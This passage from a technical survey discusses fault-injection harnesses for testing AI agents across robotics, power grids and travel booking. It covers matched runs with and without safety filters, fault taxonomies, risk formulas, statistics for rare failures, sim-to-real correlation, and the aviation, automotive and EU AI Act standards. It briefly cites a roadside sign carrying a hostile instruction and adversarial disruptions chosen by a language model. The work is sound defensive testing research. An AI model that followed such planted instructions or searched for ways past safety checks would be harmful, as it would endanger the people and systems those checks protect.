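Each source of randomness in the simulator needs its own seeded sequence of numbers. If all random events draw from one sequence and a fault makes the agent call an extra tool, that call may use up a number and change all the later traffic in the simulation. Even with separate sequences, a commercial language model may answer differently each time, so testers would still have to repeat the runs.

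The fault-free runs should also pass through the injector, with the fault set to "no change". This would show whether the test software itself lowers scores, as may have happened in LIBERO-MOR.

To measure the harm a fault causes despite the safety filter, the harness needs four sets of runs, with the filter on and off, both with and without the fault. A blocked action changes what follows, so testers can't tell from a run with the filter on how it would have ended with the filter off. Suppose harm occurs in 40 of 1,000 faulty runs without the filter and in 10 of 1,000 with it. The filter prevents three quarters of the harmful outcomes. If harm also occurs in 2 of 1,000 fault-free runs with the filter on, the fault adds 8 harmful outcomes per 1,000 runs despite the filter. Testers can switch the filter off safely only in a simulator.

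The module has to measure harm separately from success. In 82 valid runs, Tian and colleagues' arms completed the task despite a safety violation. For instance, one arm let go of an object before the receiver was ready.

The log should describe the whole set-up, because the model's name alone is not enough to interpret a result. *HarnessRisk* (2026) tested 14 combinations of language models and "harnesses", which here means the software wrapped around a model to make it an agent. The models' safety rankings changed markedly from one harness to another.

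The harness also needs a single simulated clock that includes the agent's thinking time. If the injector took a tenth of a second to process each message, a booking agent would hardly be affected, but a robot arm that expects 20 commands a second would miss two. If the clock stopped while the injector worked and ran while the agent was thinking, the test would include the agent's delays but not the injector's processing time.

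### Stale data in three systems

Stale data is a good test of the design because it can affect almost any agent. The common fault record would contain the same instruction each time: replace the current value with an older one and give it a fresh timestamp, which makes the fault silent. The modules supply the rest. A booking agent falls outside the survey's four fields, so it also tests how far the idea extends. The numbers are invented, and those for the grid match the earlier example of false solar readings:

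| | Robot arm | Grid controller | Booking agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stale value | Camera image | Voltage reading | Fare in a search result |
| Age | 0.4 seconds | 10 minutes | 1 hour |
| Change since then | An item on a conveyor belt has moved 10 cm | Voltage has risen from 1.030 to 1.040 | The fare has risen from £180 to £240 |
| Proposed action | Close the gripper at the old position | Raise the solar export cap, which adds 0.016 | Buy the ticket, within a £200 limit |
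| Filter that fails | Collision check using the same image | Solver check using the same reading | Spending check using the same search result |
| Independent check | Force sensor in the gripper | Smart meter | Fare in the payment request |
| Harm | Contact force above the limit | Voltage of 1.056, above the 1.05 limit | A charge £40 over the limit |

All three filters fail because they use the same stale data as the agent. The harness could rerun each task with the independent check on and count how often it prevents the harm. The force sensor would react only after contact, while the other two checks could stop the action before then.

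The example also shows that activation needs a precise definition. If the belt has stopped, an image from 0.4 seconds ago may be identical to the current one, in which case the agent receives nothing false. The harness should count a stale-data fault as activated only if the value that reached the agent differs from the current true value by more than normal measurement error.

The harness can record age in seconds, but age doesn't work as a common severity scale, since the fare is 9,000 times as old as the image. Counting missed updates doesn't work either, because fares have no fixed update rate, although the image is eight frames old if the camera takes 20 a second and the voltage is two readings old if one arrives every five minutes. Someone who knows the field has to decide which ages are realistic.

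### A common vocabulary for faults

Sharing fault records also requires common names for faults. *From Agent Failure Paths to Quantified Residual Risk* (Karim, Sitharaman and colleagues, 2026) proposes a scheme called CPSAINT, which divides any agent system into seven layers. Each layer can fail in five ways: corruption, delay, omission, replay and coupling abuse. The paper does not define coupling abuse, but in its examples the term refers to the last step, where a bad decision affects the motors or an outside workflow.

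Applying the scheme to faults from the earlier cases gives at least one match for every layer:

| Layer | What it covers | Fault from the cases | Failure mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical state | The machine or other hardware | Worn gripper pads | Corruption |
| Sensors | Sensing and incoming signals | Camera switched off | Omission |
| Data | Stored information and model inputs | Solar system recorded on the wrong phase | Corruption |
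| Compute | Decision logic | Perception slowed by projected patterns | Delay |
| Actuators | Movements and other actions with outside effects | Card charge sent twice | Replay |
| Environment | Surroundings and outside parties | Roadside sign with a hostile instruction | Coupling abuse |
| Time | Timing and synchronisation | Late steering command | Delay |

Karim and colleagues describe a failure as a path, an ordered list of layers and failure modes in which each step can lead to the next. In their warehouse robot example, a corrupted sensor reading corrupts the data, which delays the computation, so the robot misses its deadline and moves unsafely. In their banking example, a corrupted loan record leads to a corrupted decision, a late review and misuse of an outside workflow. A companion formula, FRIESA-K, gives each path a risk score.

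The paths are useful because they can describe both faults in a false booking confirmation, while a single label would miss one. The change never happens (omission in the actuator layer), and the agent then receives a false success message (corruption in the data layer).

Other faults fit CPSAINT less well. It has no failure mode for events in the wrong order. Unequal delays can explain packets that arrive out of order, but an agent that pays before checking the price has made an ordering mistake with no delay involved. *Evidence-First Agentic Verification* (2026) found the same gap in another classification of agent failures and added reordering to its 13 families of faults. It also pairs each of its 637 faulty examples with a matching control.

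The failure to distinguish explicit faults from silent ones is more serious, because silent faults did far more damage than explicit ones in ToolMaze. Rabanser and colleagues inject seven types of tool fault, and at least four of them count as omission: server errors, rate limits, network failures and empty replies. A network failure produces an error message, but an empty reply can look like a search that found nothing.

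Two testers could also label the same fault differently. An agent may receive the same hour-old fare because a cache returned it again, which is a replay, or because the reply was held up in transit, which is a delay. Karim and colleagues assign network delay to the time layer, but a tester could reasonably assign a late camera image to the sensor layer.

A single path also can't describe two independent faults. Poor lighting doesn't cause a camera to move, so a robot arm with both problems needs two paths, and the notation doesn't show that they occur together. In the LIBERO-Plus experiments, such pairs of faults did more damage than their separate effects would predict.

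CPSAINT would work as an index for finding similar faults in different fields. The fault record would still need separate entries for order, overlap, severity and whether the fault produces an error signal.

### What already exists

Reinforcement learning researchers have built the closest thing to the outer harness. In *Robust Gymnasium*, Gu, Shi and colleagues (2025) say that researchers often test robust controllers in one-off environments, which can be narrow or fitted too closely to the proposed method. Their benchmark offers more than 60 simulated tasks, from walking robots to an arm in a kitchen, and three kinds of "disruptor". One changes what the agent observes, including its reward. Another changes the agent's action before the simulator carries it out. The third changes the environment, for example the wind or the length of the robot's torso.

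Users choose a task, one or more disruptors, and how often each one acts. The disruption can be random or adversarial. In one test, a language model chose false states to feed to a standard controller. These did more damage than random noise from the same range, and attacking every 100 steps did more damage than attacking every 500. However, one safety-oriented learning method did better with disruption during training and testing than without it.

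*Robust Gymnasium* covers only movement and control, and not every task supports every disruptor. Some of its tests add random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to the agent's state. That is about 6 degrees for a joint angle in radians, and 0.1 metres a second for a speed. The same setting can therefore disturb some measurements much more than others, even within one robot.

*An empirical investigation of the challenges of real-world reinforcement learning* (2020) shows how to package combined faults. Its software, the Real-World RL Suite, includes ready-made tasks that combine delayed observations and actions, noise, repeated actions, and stuck or missing sensors, so other researchers can load exactly the same combination.

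*A Trace-Based Assurance Framework for Agentic AI Orchestration* (Paduraru, Bouruc and Stefanescu, 2026) describes most of the shared machinery for language model agents. The framework records every message, tool call and memory change in a trace, then checks the trace against rules that a program can evaluate. For example, a rule might require the agent to verify a booking in the few steps before it pays. The framework also stores the seeds, tool replies and fault schedule so that testers can replay a failure after they change the software.

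The list of faults includes stale replies from a cache. A fault counts as contained if the system detects it within a set number of steps, responds within another set number, and still gives a final answer that follows the rules. This standard is stricter than requiring only that the agent keep performing well. A booking agent that receives a stale fare but happens to choose the right flight has not contained the fault, because it never noticed that the fare was stale.

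The framework can also search for the smallest disturbance that makes a system break a rule. It assigns each disturbance a cost:

cost = a × text changed + b × number of faults + c × size of the change

Text is counted in tokens, and the tester has to choose the weights a, b and c. This works for comparing two versions of one agent, but a budget of 10 would mean little when comparing a booking agent with a robot arm, because the weights for altered text have no fixed relation to those for a displaced camera.

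Paduraru and colleagues have not yet published an experiment with the framework. They note that testers who borrow tasks from existing benchmarks have to adapt the tools, actions and rules to each deployment. If even language model agents require this, a module for a new field will take far more work than the word "pluggable" suggests.

In *REGATTA*, Luong and Sanyal (2026) built and tested a harness that covers fintech, insurance and healthcare in the United States, and banking and insurance in Vietnam. For each of these five areas, they wrote 25 requirements and five faults. One fault makes the agent apply a reporting threshold of $15,000 instead of the required $10,000. REGATTA scores sets of test scenarios, rather than agents, by whether they expose these faults.

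A language model first predicts from the text of each scenario whether it should reveal the fault, and later judges whether the running agent's response did. The prediction and the later judgement disagreed for 31 to 34 per cent of the pairs of faults and test sets. A harness that only checks whether a suitable test exists would therefore poorly predict whether running that test reveals the fault.

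REGATTA puts all five faults for an area into the agent's instructions at once and has no runs with an unmodified agent. Its results therefore can't show which fault caused a bad response, or whether the agent would have failed without the faults. The faults also affect what the agent believes about the rules, not the data it receives, so REGATTA is only a partial model for the survey's proposal.

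### Should different fields share the machinery?

The best reason to share a harness is that the same mistakes recur across fields. In the junction experiment, and probably in Rabanser and colleagues' tool tests, many runs counted as faulty contained no fault the agent could see. A shared harness that logs whether each fault activated would have made this obvious, and a correction to it would reach every field at once.

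A shared harness would also make combined faults easier to test. Twenty faults make 190 pairs, which is too many to set up by hand, but a scheduler can run them all or search for the worst ones. Al-Refai and colleagues point out that researchers usually test attacks on cameras, positioning signals, networks and models separately. A real attacker can combine them, and a defence that works at one layer may fail when the attack also affects another.

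A shared report format would also help engineers and regulators. Al-Refai and colleagues want every evaluation to include a scorecard with measures such as the rate of unsafe actions and how often humans override the agent. They compare this with aviation and car safety, where graded assurance levels developed over decades and let engineers understand certificates for other companies' products. Engineers currently have no common measure for comparing a test of a grid agent with a test of a drone planner.

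Several works give reasons not to rely on such comparisons, although none opposes a shared harness outright. Luong and Sanyal advise reading their results separately for each area. In American fintech, the share of faults detected fell from 56 per cent at the prediction stage to 34 per cent when the agent ran. In the two Vietnamese areas, it rose from 48 to 58 per cent and from 41 to 56 per cent. An average over all five areas would hide these opposite changes. The harness can avoid this by always reporting each area separately, with severity in physical units.

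*Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* points out that simulations are only as good as their models and assumptions, and that evidence from one robot, task or configuration may no longer hold after a significant change. If the grid simulator is accurate and the robot simulator is not, comparing the two agents partly measures the difference between their simulators. A common harness can't fix a bad simulator, but it could require each module to include a comparison with real equipment. For the robot arm, this could be as simple as remounting one camera and checking whether the success rate falls by the predicted amount.

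A shared test also gives every developer the same target. AutoAttack showed that a standard attack can be useful, but also that later attacks can outperform it. The usual way to stop developers from tuning their agents to a test is to keep part of it secret, but this can fail unnoticed. A code audit found that REGATTA's original routine for holding back requirements had withheld none in three of the five areas, and only one or two per test set in the others. An independent organisation could hold the secret fault schedules and replace them regularly.

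Generalists may also get the details of a field wrong. When Luong and Sanyal audited their 125 requirements, 24 misstated the rule in force and another 46 had outdated or incorrect citations. Only 24 passed every check, and no human had reviewed those. A robot module's force limits or a grid module's voltage rules could contain similar errors. This is a good reason to let specialists define harm, and to audit each module before anyone uses its results.

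*Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* also assumes no common acceptable level of residual risk for different machines and uses. If that is right, no single pass mark can apply to both a robot arm and a booking agent, though both could still be tested with the shared scheduler, log and matched runs. The paper proposes six levels, T0 to T5, for the strength of evidence about a specified system in a specified setting. A shared harness could supply some of that evidence without requiring every field to accept the same risk.

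## Comparing residual risk across applications

Even if a robot arm and a booking agent can't share a pass mark, an engineer may still want to know which of them does more harm. The delivery robot's residual risk calculation can answer this, with its two middle steps combined into one:

harmful events per hour = faults per hour × chance of an unsafe action given the fault × chance that the safety filter misses it

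The table applies this to two invented systems. System A is a robot arm that works near people, and system B is an online travel booking service.

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Faults per hour | 2 | 50 |
| Chance of an unsafe action, per fault | 0.4 | 0.05 |
| Chance that the filter misses it | 0.001 | 0.2 |
| Harmful events per hour | 0.0008 | 0.5 |

System A's agent is less robust than system B's. If every unsafe action spoils a task and nothing else goes wrong, retained performance is 0.6 for A and 0.95 for B. But A causes one harmful event every 1,250 hours and B causes one every two hours, because A meets fewer faults and has a far better filter. Retained performance reflects only how well the agent handles faults, so it can't be used to rank systems by risk.

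Halving the unsafe actions in system B would reduce its harmful events to 0.25 an hour, while a filter as good as A's would reduce them much further, to 0.0025 an hour.

The product is only correct if testers measure the filter on the unsafe actions that these faults cause. Xia's smart meter check, for example, missed far more unsafe requests when phase records were wrong than when solar data was false. If a system faces several kinds of fault, testers therefore need to calculate a separate product for each and add them up.

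### Consequences and units

The ranking can change when the cost of each harmful event is included. Suppose a harmful event costs £50,000 on average in system A, where the arm may injure someone, and £40 in system B, where a customer pays too much. The expected cost is then £40 an hour for A and £20 an hour for B. A is riskier whenever its average harmful event costs more than 625 times as much as B's.

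Many people would object to weighing an injury against a large number of wrong charges, whatever the total amount. Reporting the event rate and the type of harm separately lets readers judge for themselves how to compare the harms.

The comparison also depends on the unit of exposure. If the arm makes 60 movements an hour, it causes one harmful event per 75,000 movements. If the service takes 100,000 bookings an hour, it causes one per 200,000 bookings. The service therefore causes more harmful events per hour but fewer per task. Both units are valid, since a factory manager might care about risk per hour, while a customer cares about the risk in a single booking.

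### A formula for any system

FRIESA-K, the formula that Karim and colleagues use to score CPSAINT failure paths, is meant for agents of every kind:

risk = (F × Rᵢ × E × S × A) / K

F is how often the threat occurs, Rᵢ is how easily it can reach the system, and E is how feasible it is to exploit. S is the severity of the final consequence, and A is how far the damage spreads along the way. K is how effective the controls are.

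K is the probability of catastrophe within a set time under baseline controls, divided by the same probability under the controls being assessed. If better controls cut the probability from 0.6 to 0.2, K is 3. Both probabilities come from a model in which the system moves at random between states such as safe, compromised, detected, contained, recovered and catastrophic.

FRIESA-K can reproduce the simpler calculation when its inputs are measured frequencies and probabilities. For the invented systems, F is the fault rate, E is the chance of an unsafe action, and the other threat factors are 1. A filter that misses 0.001 of unsafe actions has a K of 1,000, and one that misses 0.2 has a K of 5. The scores are 2 × 0.4 / 1,000 = 0.0008 and 50 × 0.05 / 5 = 0.5, the same as before.

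Karim and colleagues' own examples use assumed inputs. They scored their warehouse robot and banking agent, each over 0.75 seconds:

| | Warehouse robot | Banking agent |
|---|---|---|
| Severity × amplification | 1,800,000 × 1.65 | 900,000 × 1.25 |
| Chance of catastrophe with controls | 0.506 | 0.223 |
| K | 1.527 | 1.339 |
| Risk score | 2,563,283 | 966,412 |
| 95th percentile when inputs vary | 6,766,279 | 2,348,066 |

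The robot's score is 2.65 times the bank's, and its assumed product of severity and amplification is 2.64 times as large. The other factors almost cancel out, so the difference in scores mainly reflects those assumptions.

Karim and colleagues state that the scores are not calibrated to monetary or physical losses and that readers should use them only for comparison. But without calibration, even a comparison between a robot and a bank depends on the values chosen for them, 1,800,000 for one and 900,000 for the other.

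K also omits the absolute level of risk. Controls that cut the chance of catastrophe from 0.8 to 0.4 get the same K as controls that cut it from 0.002 to 0.001. The threat factors must account for that difference, and in these examples they are assumed too.

The choice of time window also affects the result. A robot can hit someone in 0.75 seconds, but a loan review takes much longer. The full score includes a penalty for time spent in a degraded state that nobody can observe. This penalty is negligible over 0.75 seconds, but it became the largest term when Karim and colleagues ran a clinical example over 12 hours. The user also chooses the weight of this penalty.

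FRIESA-K is more convincing for comparing protections within one system, where severity stays the same. Weakening the robot's detection or response raised its score most, while the bank's score depended mainly on detection. An engineer would need measured rates before relying on even this ranking.

### How little a clean test proves

Measured rates have limits of their own. Suppose an agent completes 500 independent runs without a failure. If its true failure rate is p, the chance of such a result is (1 − p)⁵⁰⁰. Setting this to 0.05 gives the highest failure rate that the test can't rule out with 95 per cent confidence:

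p = 1 − 0.05^(1/500) ≈ 0.006

Five hundred runs without a failure show only that the failure rate is probably below 0.6 per cent. This figure comes from the rule of three, an approximation that divides 3 by the number of failure-free runs. *ANI-Gamut* (2026), a benchmark plan for agents that operate networks, uses the rule to calculate that showing a damage rate below 1 per cent takes a few hundred runs per condition.

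For large passenger aircraft, regulators expect a catastrophic failure condition to occur less than about once in a billion flight hours. If each of the 500 runs lasts a minute, the test covers 8.3 hours and puts an upper bound of about 0.36 an hour on the failure rate, 360 million times the aviation figure. Demonstrating the aviation figure directly would take about three billion hours without a failure.

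Ten thousand simulators, each running 100 times faster than real time, could cover those hours in 125 days, so computing power may not be the main obstacle for a simple controller. But the result would describe the simulated world, and a simulator error that affects the outcome once in a million hours would make it worthless.

Each failure during the test raises the number of runs required. *CORE-RL* (2026) calculates how many runs it takes to show, with 90 per cent confidence, that a learned controller fails less than 5 per cent of the time. The test requires 45 runs if none fail, 77 if one fails, 105 if two fail and 132 if three fail.

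Testers should choose one of these plans beforehand. A controller that fails in exactly 5 per cent of runs has about a 10 per cent chance of passing the 45-run test. If testers extend the test to 77 runs whenever they see one failure in the first 45, that chance rises to 14.5 per cent.

When testers expect some failures, they can plan with a formula from *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026):

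n ≥ (z / d)² × p̂

Here n is the number of runs, p̂ is the expected failure rate, d is the acceptable margin of error, and z is 1.96 for 95 per cent confidence. Measuring a failure rate of 0.0005 to within 0.0005 takes about 7,700 runs. The formula does not work when there are no failures, because p̂ = 0 gives n = 0. *ANI-Gamut* therefore recommends interval methods that remain valid near zero.

All these figures assume independent runs. The 168,000 robot episodes that Cui and colleagues ran on 40 tasks were not independent. If they had been, and an agent had completed every one, the rule of three would put its failure rate below 0.002 per cent. If runs of the same task always succeeded or failed together, there would be only 40 independent results, and the upper limit would be 7.2 per cent.

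Fault injection makes the problem easier because testers can measure each step separately. For system A, showing by observation alone that harmful events occur less than 0.0008 times an hour would take about 3,750 hours without a harmful event. Injecting the faults would take 7,500 runs instead, however rare real faults are. Feeding unsafe actions straight to the filter would take about 3,000 trials. Injecting faults assumes that they resemble real ones, and feeding in unsafe actions adds the assumption that those actions are realistic too.

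Comparing two designs takes fewer runs than proving that either is safe. *ANI-Gamut* replays the same random faults for each design, so testers can count the cases where only one design causes damage.

### Estimating rare failures

Rare-event simulation estimates the probability of an unlikely event without waiting for it to happen by chance. One such method, importance sampling, makes dangerous conditions more common in the simulator and then corrects the estimate for their increased frequency.

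Suppose a drone crashes only in a violent gust, which occurs on one flight in 10,000. A tester simulates the gust on half of 1,000 flights, and the drone crashes on 100 of them. Each crash counts as 0.0001 / 0.5 = 0.0002 of a crash, because the gust was 5,000 times as common in the simulation as in reality. The estimated crash rate is 100 × 0.0002 / 1,000 = 0.00002, or one flight in 50,000. Ordinary simulation would need an average of 50,000 flights to produce one crash.

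The tester has to know which conditions to make more common. The cross-entropy method finds them by repeatedly shifting the simulated conditions towards those that came closest to a failure. Subset simulation divides a rare event into more common steps. If one flight in ten comes within 10 metres of a building, one in ten of those comes within 3 metres, and one in ten of those hits it, the crash rate is 0.001. The tester can estimate the probability of each step from a few hundred runs by continuing from the flights that reached the previous step.

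Lee and colleagues, who developed adaptive stress testing, list importance sampling and the cross-entropy method among the ways to find rare failures faster. Their own method gives the probability of the most likely route to a failure, not the total failure rate. Formal verification can prove that a model contains no failures, but it is hard to apply to large, complicated systems.

Like adaptive stress testing, these methods depend on the assumed probabilities. If the violent gust actually occurs on one flight in 1,000, the crash rate above is ten times too low. Wrongly assuming independence can cause even larger errors. In the earlier drone example, the same 10 per cent packet loss produced about 900 times as many long interruptions when the losses came in bursts, so an estimate that treated each packet separately would miss nearly all of them.

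The method can also miss an entire cause of failure. If the simulator never puts dirt on the lens, resampling will never include the crashes that dirt causes. Attacks are also a problem because they have no natural frequency.

### Do laboratory faults predict field failures?

All these estimates rely on artificial faults having roughly the same effect as real ones. Image recognition has the longest record of evidence on this. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, evaluated 204 models under 213 test conditions. Some conditions used photographs digitally altered with blur, noise, simulated fog or adversarial changes. Others used unaltered photographs from new sources, such as ImageNetV2, which was made by repeating the original data collection for the standard ImageNet test.

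Better models tend to score higher on every test, so a simple comparison of scores can make two kinds of robustness look related when they aren't. Taori and colleagues removed this effect with a measure called effective robustness:

effective robustness = accuracy on the new test − accuracy predicted from the standard test

A model's effective robustness is its score on a new test minus the score predicted from the trend across ordinary models. If models that score 80 per cent on the standard test usually score 70 per cent on the new one, a model that scores 80 and 73 has an effective robustness of 3 percentage points.

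Effective robustness to digital corruptions had a correlation of 0.24 with effective robustness on ImageNetV2, so one explained about 6 per cent of the variation in the other. For adversarial changes the correlation was −0.05. Training on much larger and more varied image datasets helped with several of the natural tests, but not always, and usually only a little.

The results from Taori and colleagues are a serious warning about average corruption scores, but they test fault injection only in a limited way. ImageNetV2 contains new photographs, not pictures from faulty cameras, so there was little reason to expect a model's handling of blur to predict its score on them. Some individual corruptions also predicted better than the average, and the results don't rule out that a specific artificial fault could predict its natural counterpart.

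Laugros, Caplier and Ospici (2021), in *Using Synthetic Corruptions to Measure Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts*, examined whether a better choice of corruptions would better predict robustness to natural shifts. They sorted 40 corruptions into six groups, putting two together if training on one also helped with the other. Tests that covered more groups predicted this robustness better. The average correlation with ObjectNet, a set of images of objects in unusual positions and settings, was 0.695 with six corruptions from two groups and 0.757 with one from each of the six groups.

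These correlations are much higher than those Taori and colleagues found, even for ImageNetV2. The main reason is probably that Laugros and colleagues compared drops in accuracy without subtracting the trend. They also used only 21 models. Their advice to vary the types of fault still seems sound, because five kinds of blur mostly test the same weakness.

A closer match to fault injection comes from Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues (2025), in *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?*. They tested models that label every pixel of a driving scene, using both artificial corruptions and real photographs taken in bad conditions:

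| Artificial corruption | Real condition | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Average of 15 types | All adverse conditions | 0.759 |
| Snow | Snow | 0.867 |
| Frost | Fog | 0.680 |
| Fog | Fog | 0.349 |
| Changed brightness | Night | 0.270 |

Agnihotri and colleagues' results for fog and night are evidence against their conclusion that artificial corruptions can reliably replace photographs of real ones. Artificial frost predicted performance in real fog better than artificial fog did, which suggests that a corruption named after a real condition may not reproduce it well. The researchers also compared raw scores, so part of the correlation between artificial and real results may reflect that some models are better at everything.

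For robots, *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) compared 11,800 simulated runs with 1,115 real ones. Five vision-language-action models performed nine tabletop tasks with altered images, layouts, instructions or objects. The average rank correlation between simulation and reality, where 1 means both rank the models in the same order, ranged from 0.40 to 0.70 across three simulators. These figures are rough, because two unrelated rankings of five models would reach 0.70 in a single comparison about one time in nine.

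The simulators also differed in which changes did the most damage. On the real robot, unfamiliar objects reduced performance most, followed by changed layouts, reworded instructions and altered images. The REALM simulator reproduced this order, but in VLA-Arena changed layouts were by far the most damaging. A developer who relied on VLA-Arena might have worked on layout changes first, even though unfamiliar objects were the larger problem on the real robot.

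Simulated and real results can agree closely. *MolmoSpaces* (2026), a simulation platform for robots, reports a correlation of 0.96 between simulated results and 752 real trials of picking up objects. But this result covers ordinary performance, not performance under injected faults. A high correlation also doesn't mean the simulated and real failure rates are equal. If every model fails twice as often in reality as in simulation, the correlation is perfect but the risk estimate is half what it should be.

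Kwok, Lin and Luo (2026), in *DataTrace*, found a striking example of this problem. They tested agents that trace wrong figures in a database back to their cause, first with injected faults and then with 40 real incidents. These are the shares of cases in which each model found the cause:

| Model | Injected faults | Real incidents |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 68.8% | 97.4% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 41.4% | 5.0% |
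| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 19.5% | 0% |

The order stayed the same, but DeepSeek solved far fewer than the two in five cases a buyer might have expected. Almost all the real incidents were queries that ran without an error but answered the wrong question, whereas many injected faults broke the data or its structure. Kwok and colleagues therefore warn against treating injected faults as a sample of natural ones. The injected cases also came from a wider range of databases, which may account for some of the difference in results.

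Fault injectors may be unable to produce many real faults. *Real Faults in Deep Learning Fault Benchmarks* (2024) reports that an existing tool could fully reproduce only 20 per cent of the documented programming faults in several collections, partly because it didn't support the software framework in which one collection's faults occurred. De Rosa and colleagues add that even a fault of the right type may be unrepresentative if it is in the wrong place or activates under the wrong conditions.

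Laboratory faults are therefore more useful for finding weaknesses and comparing similar agents than for predicting a failure rate. Before multiplying the three steps to estimate risk, testers should at least check the second step against some real incidents and weight the injected faults by how often each kind occurs in service.

### Grading the evidence

Older safety-critical industries also had little evidence about rare failures, so they graded how much care a system needs by the harm it could cause. Al-Refai and colleagues hope to develop something similar for agents.

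The aviation standard DO-178C assigns software to one of five levels, from A, where a failure could contribute to a catastrophe, to E, where a failure would have no effect on safety. Developers must meet 71 objectives at level A, 26 at level D and none at level E. The objectives cover areas such as requirements, reviews and test coverage. The standard doesn't give the software a numerical failure rate, partly because nobody could verify one by testing.

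Car engineers use ISO 26262, which defines four automotive safety integrity levels (ASILs), from A to D. They rate each hazard's severity (up to 3), exposure (how common the driving situation is, up to 4) and controllability (how hard it is for people to avoid the harm, up to 3). A total of 10 gives level D, 9 gives C, 8 gives B and 7 gives A. Lower totals require only normal quality management.

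Suppose a car's automatic driving system might miss a pedestrian on a city street. The harm could be fatal (3), the situation is very common (4) and nobody may be able to react in time (3), so the hazard is level D. If the same failure could occur only in a rare situation (2 instead of 4), the hazard would be level B. The level determines how hard engineers must work to keep the fault rare, and the fault's frequency isn't part of the rating.

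The process industry combines the two approaches. Rabanser and colleagues note that the safety integrity levels in IEC 61508 link consequences to both development rigour and a target failure probability. For systems in continuous use, the strictest level requires less than one dangerous failure in 100 million hours. A few hundred agent runs cannot come close to showing that either.

These standards don't fit learned agents easily. As Rabanser and colleagues point out, DO-178C expects software to behave consistently, but a language model may respond differently to the same request. Hazards can also arise when every component works as designed, such as when a camera can't see well in low sun. A separate automotive standard, SOTIF, covers these hazards.

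ISO 26262 does suit agents with safety filters in one way, because it lets engineers divide a safety requirement between two sufficiently independent components. A simple filter could then meet the full level D requirement, while the neural network would need only normal quality management. System A, with its weak agent and strong filter, roughly follows this design. The design would not be acceptable if the agent and filter relied on the same muddy camera.

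Graded levels allow a limited comparison between fields. They can show that a grid controller and a robot arm both received the scrutiny appropriate to a fatal hazard, but not that the two are equally likely to kill someone. Levels from different standards aren't interchangeable because the standards define harm and evidence differently.

### Article 15 of the EU AI Act

European law also sets no single number. Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to achieve an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their life. They must be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies, whether inside the system or in its surroundings. Backups and fail-safe plans are listed as possible solutions. The article also requires protection against deliberate attacks, including manipulated training data and adversarial inputs.

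Fault injection could supply evidence for nearly all of this, and developers now have more time to gather it. The main high-risk duties were due to apply from August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses that the Act lists as high-risk and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws regulate. The National Law Review article *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* reported in July 2026 that the change took effect on 27 July.

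The Act treats the applications in the earlier cases differently. Its high-risk list includes agents that serve as safety components in the electricity supply, but normally not flight booking agents. Cars and aircraft have their own approval laws, so Article 15 doesn't apply to them directly, although the EU must take the article's requirements into account when it updates those laws.

Article 13 of the EU AI Act requires the instructions for a high-risk system to state the levels of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity the developer tested it for, along with known circumstances that could affect them. A grid operator could use this information to compare two products. But the Act sets no common list of faults or severity scale, so one developer might report tests with missing voltage readings and the other tests with false ones.
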